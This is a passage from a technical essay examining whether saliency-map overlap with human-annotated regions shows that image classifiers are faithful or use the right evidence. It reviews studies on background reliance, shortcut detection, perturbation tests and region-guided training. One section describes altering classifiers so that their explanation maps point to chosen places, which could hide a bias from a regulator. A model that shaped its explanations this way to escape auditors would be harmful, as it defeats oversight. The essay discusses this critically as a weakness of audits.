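| Object on a background of its class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a random background | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Difference between the last two | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Across all the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. They could not fully explain why training on ImageNet reduced the difference. More training pictures and finer classes had little effect.

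They also report that networks trained on the nine classes needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, classifying the original correctly but failing with a random background. Some of these failures probably come from pasting the object onto a new background, because the ImageNet network lost 13.9 points when the object moved to another background of its own class, more than twice the further loss when the background no longer matched the class.

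Newer networks still use context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including transformers and models trained on both pictures and text. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original pictures. When they removed the object and filled the gap with software, six representative networks still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

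Xiao and colleagues had avoided this way of filling gaps because software that has learned from photographs might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the process, but some of the 13.3% could still come from such traces. The older method also gave away something about the class, because it covered the object's box with strips of background but left the size of the box visible. A network trained only on objects without backgrounds was right about 23% of the time on pictures made this way.

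Bersch and colleagues also varied how badly the background fitted the object. For two classes $i$ and $j$, they took the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ with which a trained classifier scores them, and calculated

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

They rescaled these distances and averaged them over ten networks. Accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points in total, as the distance between the object's class and the background's original class grew. Accuracy rose instead for a minority of backgrounds, more often man-made than natural. The steady decline also depends on how one measures distance, since distances based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves.

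In both sets of experiments, the object contributed most of the evidence and the background supported it. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use backgrounds as context and may need them when an object is blurry or distorted. Xiao and colleagues still think that the networks depend on backgrounds more than people do, because most ImageNet objects are recognisable without a background. This is an inference from the pictures, and measuring the difference would require people to name the same objects on the same swapped backgrounds.

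A defender can reply that the comparison can use more than one region. Bang and colleagues scored smile classifiers against five facial regions to avoid penalising a model for using a different but equally valid part of the face. An auditor could similarly allow for context by adding the tracks to the region for a locomotive. This works best if the auditor chooses the regions in advance and reports a separate score for each. If a hit on any region counts, each added region makes the test easier to pass. With five non-overlapping regions that each cover 10% of the picture, a random point has a 50% chance of landing in one of them.

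The auditor also has to decide which context to allow. Tracks seem acceptable for a locomotive and snow does not for a husky, although both predict the label, because after deployment huskies will also appear on grass while locomotives will rarely appear off the tracks. A region drawn on this basis marks the evidence a model may use, whether or not people use it. This is reasonable to audit, but low overlap then shows that the model used disallowed evidence, without showing that it reasons differently from people.

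### The right place and the wrong feature

High overlap with the region can't rule out a shortcut inside the object, such as the redness of an apple. Testing the model on pictures of green apples and red balls can reveal this shortcut, because a model that relies on colour would misclassify both.

The seal detector that Zhou and colleagues tested in *On Thin Ice* seems to have a milder form of this problem. On real seals, its saliency maps mostly highlighted the animals' bodies. But it also identified a patch of black ice as a seal, with a confidence of 0.58, and the maps highlighted the ice. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector was responding to a visual similarity between seals and dark ice. When the dark shape is a seal, the same response produces high overlap, which doesn't reveal the problem.

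Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, describe a stranger case. They say that a classifier overinterprets a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in areas that contain nothing meaningful to people. To find such areas, they search for a minimal set of pixels $S$ with

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $f_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$, $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ masked, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search repeatedly removes the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least.

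They applied this ranking to CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, and kept the top 5% of pixels, about 51 of 1,024. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | Full pictures | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | Trained and tested on chosen 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
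| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people who saw only the chosen 5% of pixels in each of 100 pictures classified them correctly 19.2% of the time on average, compared with about 94% for people who see full pictures. Suppose all 51 chosen pixels in one picture lie on a horse. Saliency coverage would then be 1, the pointing game would count a hit, and a coarse method such as Grad-CAM might show a smooth patch on the animal. The network would appear to recognise the horse as a person does, although most people couldn't identify it from those pixels.

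On ImageNet, Inception v3, a convolutional network, could reach 90% confidence from an average of 9% of a picture's pixels, and these were often outside the object. For a pizza they were mainly on the plate and the table, for a panda they included the bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Overlap scores would flag such cases if the saliency method found the same pixels.

It is less clear that networks rely on these pixels when given the whole picture. Pictures missing 95% of their pixels are unlike the full pictures the networks were trained on, so the masking itself may cause their confidence. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the pixel subsets selected using it, but a second ResNet18 correctly classified only 25.8% of them. Carter and colleagues infer that networks can learn many different patterns from the same data. Another explanation is that the search exploits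 quirks of the particular network it is run on.

The new networks trained only on the chosen pixels are better evidence, because their accuracy on unseen pictures shows that those pixels carry information about the class. But the search chose the pixels to support the first network's answer, so their positions alone may reveal that answer. Training a network with every chosen pixel painted the same colour would show how much of the accuracy comes from the positions.

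High overlap can also accompany a wrong decision. Bersch and colleagues worked out which class each patch supported in a vision transformer, and found pictures in which many patches supported the right object but the final answer was wrong. A map of the patches' evidence would overlap well with the object in these pictures, although that evidence did not determine the answer. Using the patches to re-rank the network's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the same pictures the team had analysed.

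### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Overlap scores would be most useful in practice if they could expose a shortcut before anyone thinks of it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays or name dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

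They tested whether a network had learned the shortcut by adding the shortcut to pictures that the network assigned to other classes. They counted a network as a shortcut model if this changed its prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and as a normal model if this happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

They then calculated saliency maps for pictures containing the tag and compared each one with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their measure was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones.

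| Task | Vanilla gradients, shortcut model | Vanilla gradients, normal model | Guided backpropagation, shortcut model | Guided backpropagation, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of vanilla gradients that passes back only positive signals. The normal models' maps resemble the ideal shortcut map nearly as much as the shortcut models' maps do, and in one case more. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can indicate a shortcut that the model doesn't use. This counts against the second step of the argument, though structural similarity is also higher when two maps are blank in the same places, which may raise all these values.

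An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might inspect only pictures without it. On those pictures, the bone-age maps of the shortcut model and the normal model had a similarity of 0.37 with vanilla gradients and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut. But 0.37 is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the vanilla gradient maps did differ. Whether the difference should worry an engineer depends on how similar the maps of two normal models would be. None of the saliency methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

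Overlap scores also can't show that a model relies on a shortcut if the test pictures don't contain it, because the map can't highlight it. In the coloured-square experiment with digits, every picture had a square.

A rare shortcut is also easy to miss. *EXSUM*, by Zhou and colleagues, describes a collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which most positive pictures carry one hospital's watermark. The paper notes that when people say a model relies on such a mark, they mean it does so in any picture that contains the mark. An average over the dataset can support this claim if the mark is common. But suppose that only 5% of the pictures contain it, and that the peak falls inside the region in 5% of those pictures and in 70% of the others. The average is then about 67%, only three points below the rate for pictures without the watermark. Even among the pictures where the peak falls outside the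 region, only one in seven would contain the mark.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps (vanilla gradients averaged over noisy copies of the picture), one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings for two of these conditions.

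| Shown to participants | Normal model, shortcuts unknown | Shortcut model, shortcuts unknown | Normal model, shortcuts known | Shortcut model, shortcuts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that people with saliency maps did not clearly reject the shortcut model, even when they knew what might be wrong. A rating of 3 is indeed not a rejection, but both groups rated the shortcut model lower than the normal one when they had the maps, and neither did without them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is also more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

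These ratings fit the most modest defence of overlap scores, which is that a low score is a reason to investigate a model. How useful this is depends on how often sound models also score low. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and that low overlap flags 8 of them and 27 of the other 90 (30%). Of the 35 flagged models, 8 (23%) rely on a shortcut. That is more than twice the original rate, but most flagged models are still sound. A false alarm rate of 30% is plausible, because one of the three smile classifiers trained on balanced data almost never had its peak on the mouth.

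In this example, only 2 of the 65 unflagged models (3%) rely on a shortcut. This low rate is reassuring only about shortcuts outside the region. If the shortcut is the colour of the apple, which is inside the region, the model is not flagged however strongly it relies on that colour.

Once a model has been flagged, altering its pictures can show whether the suspected area matters. When Zhou and colleagues tested this on seals, masking eliminated the detection in 97% of cases, noise in 80% and blurring in 21%. This test doesn't require any assumption about how people recognise seals. However, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a masked seal looks unlike anything in the training pictures, so the mask itself may disturb the detector. Masking an equal area of ice next to the seal would show how large this effect is.

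## Judging an explanation method by its agreement with the region

Researchers also use overlap scores to compare explanation methods. They apply several saliency methods to the same classifier and pictures, then rank the methods by how well their maps agree with the region. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, object that such tests conflate plausibility with faithfulness. When the model relies on the background, as in the husky example, a faithful map has to miss the box. Research on text has the same problem. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists the use of human-annotated explanations as ground truth as one of its traps. Many of the papers it discusses evaluate a method by comparing its word weights with sentiment labels for individual words.

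### How a biased method can win

Suppose a classifier's main evidence lies inside the box in a share $q$ of the pictures. A saliency method finds that evidence with probability $a$ and otherwise puts its peak at a random point, which falls inside the box with probability $p$. Its expected accuracy in the pointing game is

$$aq + (1-a)p.$$

This increases with $a$ as long as $q$ is greater than $p$. If the classifier uses the object more often than chance, the more faithful of two such methods gets the higher score.

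But some methods may favour the object whatever the classifier does, for instance because they respond to strong edges. If this happens with probability $b$, the expected accuracy becomes

$$b + (1-b)\big[aq + (1-a)p\big],$$

and a larger $b$ raises the score too. The table compares two methods for a classifier that uses the object in 80% of pictures and the background in the rest, with boxes that cover 25% of each picture.

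| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Pointing accuracy | Background evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and unbiased | 0.9 | 0 | 74.5% | 90% |
| Less accurate, drawn to objects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76.3% | 25% |

The second method scores higher, although it would miss most of the cases an auditor cares about. A perfectly faithful method would score 80%, so any higher score would suggest bias. With a real classifier nobody knows $q$, and a score of 90% could mean either that the classifier nearly always uses the object or that the method nearly always highlights it.

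One way to detect this bias is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and recalculate the maps. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation failed this test because its maps did not change enough. Such maps can't be explaining what the network learned, even if they trace the object closely. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful.

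A method's settings can also raise its score by hiding evidence. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, explain medical classifiers with Integrated Gradients and call saliency outside the diseased area spurious. They replace the usual black baseline, which assigns no saliency to dark signs of disease, with a generated healthy version of the same scan. They prove that a perfect healthy version, which differs from the scan only in the pixels responsible for the prediction, puts all the saliency on those pixels.

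However, a healthy baseline also hides any evidence that it shares with the scan. Suppose a classifier's output is $l \times t$, where $l$ is 1 if the scan shows a lesion and $t$ is 1 if it shows a hospital's tag. For a scan with both, the credit depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Credit to lesion | Credit to tag | Relevance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank picture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
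| Healthy scan with the same tag | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each map is a correct answer to a different question, but the one with the perfect score doesn't show that the classifier needs the tag. Geiger and colleagues also require a neutral prediction for the healthy version. This requirement would detect a classifier that relies on the tag alone, but not this one, because its output falls to 0 once the lesion is gone.

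### The case for the practice

Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, defend a limited use of the pointing game. Their method looks for a gradual replacement of a picture with a neutral one, such as a blurred copy, that preserves the classification for as long as possible. They argue that if existing methods score highly, the classifier must rely significantly on confined parts of the real objects, so a useful new method should score about as well. In terms of the formula, high scores are evidence that $q$ is high, but only if the existing methods don't owe their scores to a large $b$.

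They tested their method on the first 1,000 pictures of each dataset with ResNet-50. The table gives pointing accuracy in percent.

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 70.9 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Ablation paths | 84.3 | 64.8 | 49.3 | 41.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.5 | 80.4 | 57.1 | 49.2 |

Sagemüller and Verdier can't tell whether the gap between their method and Grad-CAM is a limitation of their approach, a fixable instability or no deficiency at all. It might not be a deficiency because a method that is more sensitive to odd behaviour in the classifier would also miss more boxes. They add that the misses may be the most informative cases and that a method's score depends on how good its classifier is. They therefore advise against treating the score as the main criterion.

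The score did help them find faults in their own method. With strong smoothing, the peak tended to move into a corner of the picture, even when the mask contained enough of a dog's head to preserve the classification. On 100 VOC pictures, one such version scored 52.4%, far below the 71.4% scored by always guessing the centre. After they suppressed saliency near the borders, it scored 76.4%. Some of that gain may have come from moving peaks towards the middle, where most objects are. On the difficult pictures, where the middle is a worse guess, the gain was smaller, from 40.0% to 48.9%.

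With too little smoothing, the method found masks that fooled the classifier by changing minor details. These masks scored extremely well on the method's own criterion, which depends only on the classifier's output, but their pointing accuracy was low. More smoothing eliminated them, and pointing accuracy rose. Measuring overlap with a box can therefore reveal that a map exploits a classifier's quirks, even though the map would score well on a test based on the classifier's output.

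Agreement may also be valuable in itself, because maps that match expectations are easier to understand. In *EXSUM*, Zhou and colleagues accept this but give an example of an expectation that would have misled them. They used SHAP, which masks words to estimate each one's contribution, to explain a network that judges the sentiment of film reviews. Words such as "the" and "of" should hardly matter, but only 64% of their scores fell between −0.05 and 0.05. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the network, which gave more negative predictions when masking made a sentence ungrammatical. A method that always scored these words at zero would look more sensible but hide the bias.

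### Tests that alter the picture

Perturbation tests measure how a classifier responds when its input changes, and need no annotated region. Let $f_c$ be the probability of class $c$. The deletion test replaces a picture's $n$ pixels one after another, starting with the most salient, and insertion restores them in the same order to a blank or blurred picture. If $x^{-k}$ is the picture after $k$ deletions and $x^{+k}$ the one after $k$ insertions, the scores are approximately

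$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c(x^{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f_c(x^{+k}).$$

A faithful map should give a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Region removal (IROF) divides the picture into patches, ranks them by average saliency and removes them in that order. A higher IROF score means the probability fell faster. If a classifier relies on snow, a map of the snow can do well on all three metrics.

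The tests can disagree even when they work as intended. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog with certainty if it sees either the head or the tail, and not at all otherwise. Two maps rank four parts of the picture differently:

| Order of importance | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, snow, tail | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Body, head, tail, snow | 0.6 | 0.6 |

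The first map scores better on insertion because its top-ranked part is enough for recognition. The second scores better on deletion because it ranks both useful parts above the snow, so deletion removes both sooner. Deletion favours maps that rank every sufficient cue early, whereas one such cue is enough for insertion.

The results also depend on what replaces a deleted pixel. Blacking out a black dog removes only its texture, and blacking out the gap in a 4 changes nothing because the gap is already black. The choice of patches also affects the results of removing a region. In the earlier harbour seal example, masking the seals removed the detection far more often than blurring them did.

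The damage may also cause some of the drop in probability. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Sarpong and Commey consider one of the more defensible tests, deals with this by training a new network on the altered pictures. If the map marks the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained with randomly chosen pixels removed. ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new network instead of the original one. If a dog's head and tail are equally informative and the original network used only the head, a network trained on pictures with the heads removed can learn to use the tail, so its accuracy would barely fall even though the map was right about the original network.

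Perturbation tests and box scores can also favour different versions of one method. RISE repeatedly hides random grid cells of a picture and gives more saliency to areas that tend to be visible when the classifier's confidence is high. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, replaced the square cells with irregular polygons. On the ImageNet validation set, this modestly improved insertion and deletion scores, which test the classifier's behaviour, in every configuration, but improved pointing accuracy only with large cells. A researcher choosing cell shapes by pointing accuracy would therefore have rejected some changes that improved insertion and deletion.

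Sarpong and Commey also describe earlier research in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, so a method that ranked highest on one often ranked lowest on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where their results differ.

### Better overlap without clearly better faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of measure for a medical task. They used 3,064 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) slices from 233 patients. Each slice showed one of three types of brain tumour, and radiologists had outlined the tumours. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient's slices appeared in both the training and test data.

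They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with an added term for consistency. This term rewards the network when flipping or cropping a slice changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. For slice $x_i$ with transformation $T_i$ and Grad-CAM map $g$, the added loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},$$

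where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low if the transformed map resembles the map of the transformed slice more than it resembles the maps of other slices. It doesn't include the tumour outlines, so the network was never rewarded directly for putting saliency on the tumour. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five test groups.

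| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63 ± 1.91% | 94.87 ± 1.56% |
| Peak in tumour | 27.24 ± 3.76% | 36.02 ± 4.00% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17 ± 1.60% | 18.01 ± 2.70% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

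Both overlap scores rose, but the faithfulness tests were mixed, with insertion improving, deletion getting worse and region removal staying the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of a general gain in faithfulness. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between test groups, so the results are stronger evidence of no consistent gain than of a real conflict between the tests.

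The separate results for each tumour type show a sharper contrast within one network. These are the scores of the ordinary network for two of the types:

| Tumour | Peak in tumour | Relevance mass accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Region removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 24.98% | 10.45% | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Pituitary | 7.13% | 3.21% | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The maps for pituitary tumours nearly always peaked outside the tumour, yet they did far better than the glioma maps on deletion and region removal. The network may have recognised pituitary tumours from their surroundings, in which case a map that peaks outside the tumour could be right. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, from cues such as anatomy and the choice of slice.

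Another explanation is that removing almost anything from these slices makes the network stop predicting "pituitary". The third type, meningioma, had an insertion score of 0.96 and a deletion score of 0.69, so its probability stayed high through most of both tests. That would happen if the network tended to classify damaged slices as meningiomas. Deleting pixels in random order would show whether the map's ranking mattered.

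The study covers one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed. The five groups show variation between patients but not variation between training runs, which mattered a great deal for the smile classifiers. Some random crops kept as little as 8% of the slice and may have cut out relevant anatomy. Akter and colleagues did not measure consistency, the property the added term was meant to improve.

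The study also compares two trained networks rather than two explanation methods on one network. The added term could have made the network rely more on tumours, or it could have changed only which areas its maps highlight.

### Networks altered to produce chosen maps

A network's saliency maps can change without much change in its decisions. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) deliberately altered trained ImageNet classifiers so that the maps highlighted places they had chosen, such as the edges of the picture. Top-1 accuracy typically fell by about 2 points. When they moved ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps towards the edges, the manipulation worked by their own criterion for 97.3% of 10,000 validation pictures, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%.

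The alteration might have changed which pixels the network used, as well as its maps. To test this, Heo and colleagues removed pixels from pictures and compared an altered DenseNet121 with the original. Removing pixels chosen from the original network's map affected both networks almost identically. Pixels chosen from the altered network's map had less effect than random ones. The altered network seems to have kept using much the same pixels as the original, although they ran this check on only one altered network.

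Swapping the maps for the two classes in composite pictures of an elephant and a fire engine worked almost completely on VGG19 but not on DenseNet121. SmoothGrad, which averages many maps, was much harder to fool, and fooling it lowered top-5 accuracy by around 10 points. Grad-CAM was easy to fool even though it had passed earlier tests with randomised weights.

Heo and colleagues worry that a developer could hide a model's bias from a regulator instead of fixing it. They moved explanation maps to edges and other objects rather than onto annotated regions, but moving maps onto the region in the same way would raise the model's overlap score. A high score is therefore weak evidence if the person presenting the model had a reason and an opportunity to shape its maps.

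### Overlap scores and help to users

A researcher who cares more about usefulness than faithfulness could still defend overlap scores if well-placed maps helped people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 online participants. Each participant saw a picture, ResNet-34's predicted label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small area that best supports the prediction. Others also saw the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class.

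One group saw a map highlighting the most prominent object in a picture, which a program produced without using the classifier. The table gives average accuracy in percent. A third of the pictures had been altered to deceive the classifier.

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
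| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. A map that contained no information about the classifier helped about as much as one that explained it. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation maps or with similar pictures than with neither. Nguyen and colleagues note that the maps often covered much of the dog without pointing to a feature that distinguishes the breed. A bounding box wouldn't have pointed to one either.

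They also checked whether maps with better box scores led to better decisions, using 150 correctly classified pictures from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with IoU and 0.21 with the pointing game. For every other combination of map and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations are probably lower than the true ones, because only about two people saw each picture with each kind of map. If true accuracy averaged 80% across pictures, with a standard deviation of 15 points, even a score that predicted it perfectly would correlate with measured accuracy at only about 0.5. A correlation of 0.22 could then reflect a moderate relationship, but the correlations near zero would still be small.

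The check also leaves out wrong predictions, because the boxes belong to the correct labels. On correctly classified pictures, accepting the label was always right, so a map that made people trust the classifier more would appear to help. That trust would do harm when the classifier was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the prediction was correct.

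Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the maps were faithful, because an unfaithful map can still help people decide. Testing faithfulness requires some way of knowing what the network used.

### Tasks with known evidence

Researchers can learn where the evidence lies by designing the task themselves. CLEVR-XAI uses rendered scenes, so the pixels showing the object that a question is about can be identified exactly. A network that answers such questions reliably must presumably use some of those pixels, so the region is more likely to contain the evidence than a box around a husky is.

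The claim still rests on an assumption about what the network learned, since several rules can give the same answers on a dataset and training may find any of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures in which both the objects in the centre and those at the edge were meant to be evidence. The network reached 100% accuracy, but their tests showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave out the central objects and so score lower for agreement with the region.

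*AttributionLab* therefore uses networks whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand. The main one names the most common of several known colours in a picture. To detect a colour, it first checks whether each channel has exactly the right value. For a whole number $x$, it calculates

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big),$$

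where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$, and the second is 1 only if $x$ equals $N$. A pixel $(r,g,b)$ then matches the colour $(R,G,B)$ if

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big) = 1.$$

The network counts the pixels that match each colour and turns the counts into probabilities. In a picture with 300 orange and 200 blue pixels, every orange pixel is equal evidence for "orange" and every blue pixel is evidence against it. The correct map therefore includes signs as well as locations. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, an error that an overlap score would not detect if it ignored signs.

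Zhang and colleagues gave the network a second mode in which unfamiliar colours trigger unpredictable output, as unfamiliar inputs can in trained networks. If a deletion test replaces pixels with such a colour, the output changes partly because of the new colour. They found that conventional perturbation tests of faithfulness were unreliable in this mode, which they could show only because they already knew which pixels mattered.

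The handmade networks in *XAI-Units* follow the same idea.

### Pixels that cancel noise

Even someone who designs the whole task has to decide what counts as evidence. Suppose a classifier judges moles by how dark they are, but the lighting varies between photographs. Let $y$ be 1 for a malignant mole and −1 for a benign one, and let $n$ be the extra darkness caused by the lighting. The darkness of the mole and of the healthy skin next to it, relative to the average photograph, are

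$$x_{\text{mole}} = y + n, \qquad x_{\text{skin}} = n.$$

The difference $x_{\text{mole}} - x_{\text{skin}}$ equals $y$, so a rule that uses it is always right. If $n$ follows a standard normal distribution, the mole alone gives the right answer about 84% of the time, and the skin alone does no better than guessing. Statisticians call a variable like the skin a suppressor, because it carries no information about the label by itself but lets the model remove noise from another variable. Unlike a shortcut, a suppressor would be useless without the real evidence, and a person might sensibly use it too.

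A suppressor can make overlap scores erratic. For this rule, Integrated Gradients with an average photograph as the baseline gives the mole a score of $y + n$ and the skin a score of $-n$. Two malignant moles under different lighting then get very different results:

| Lighting | Score of mole | Score of skin | Relevance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 2$ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| $n = -2$ | −1 | 2 | 0 |

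The model uses the same rule and reaches the same correct answer both times, but all the positive saliency moves from the mole to the skin. Deletion is erratic too, because replacing the skin with average skin changes the output by $n$ and so has no effect on a photograph with average lighting, even though the rule still includes the skin.

Whether a map should highlight the skin depends on what "important" means. If it means that the model uses a pixel, the skin belongs in the region, and a benchmark that marks only the mole penalises faithful maps, as a bounding box does. If it instead means that a pixel carries information about the label, the skin doesn't belong. DFAX, which compares how common a pixel's value is in different predicted classes, would give the skin a score of zero because its darkness is distributed identically in both classes. That score would describe the data correctly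 but be misleading about what the model uses.

### What artificial tasks give up

Designing a network so that its evidence is known makes the test less realistic. A network that counts exact colours doesn't use texture, shape or context, and its task has no overlapping cues such as a dog's head and tail. A task with equally important pixels also can't show whether a method ranks weak evidence below strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging methods only on designed networks could be biased, and offer *AttributionLab* as a basic check instead. Failing it shows that a method is unfaithful for at least one network of that kind, but passing doesn't show that the method will be faithful for a network trained on photographs.

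A compromise is to plant known evidence in real data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave written reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Nothing else predicted the label, and the network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, so attention weights failed as an explanation even in this easy case.

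The planted cue makes this conclusion possible, but it is much simpler than the evidence in an ordinary review or photograph. The network could classify its inputs from the cue alone, whereas a classifier trained on real huskies may use the muzzle, fur and snow together, in proportions that nobody has set.

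## Training a model to use the region

Besides planting cues to control which evidence a dataset contains, developers can try to control which evidence a network uses by rewarding it during training when its saliency falls on the human explanation region. This can also test the region, because if it marks the evidence that the task requires, training with it should help more than training with an arbitrary region.

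### Penalties outside and rewards inside

The usual approach adds a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{region}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is low when the network predicts the right labels and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the region. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed such a term in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). It penalises gradients outside the region:

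$$L_{\text{outside}} = \sum_{i,j} (1 - H_{ij})\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ij}} \sum_k \log \hat p_k\right)^2,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of a pixel and $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Pixels inside the region add nothing to the penalty, so the network can use all of them or only a few.

With two classes, this penalty is weak when the model is uncertain. If $z$ is the difference between the two class scores and $p$ is the probability of one class, the gradient in the formula equals $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x_{ij}$. At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero, however strongly $z$ depends on the background, and at $p = 0.6$ it is only 4% of its full size. GradMask, a variant that Viviano and colleagues tested alongside it, avoids this problem by penalising the gradient of $z$ directly.

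Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, instead reward the share of positive saliency inside a bounding box, which is relevance mass accuracy (RMA):

$$L_{\text{share}} = -\text{RMA}.$$

They compare it with a term from GRADIA and RES, two methods that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. This one measures the distance between the mask and the map, after dividing the map by its maximum:

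$$L_{\text{fill}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} \left| H_{ij} - \frac{S^{+}_{ij}}{\max S^{+}} \right|.$$

IoU needs a threshold, so training can't optimise it directly with gradients. $L_{\text{fill}}$ is a workable substitute and gave the highest IoU scores in nearly all of Rao and colleagues' comparisons.

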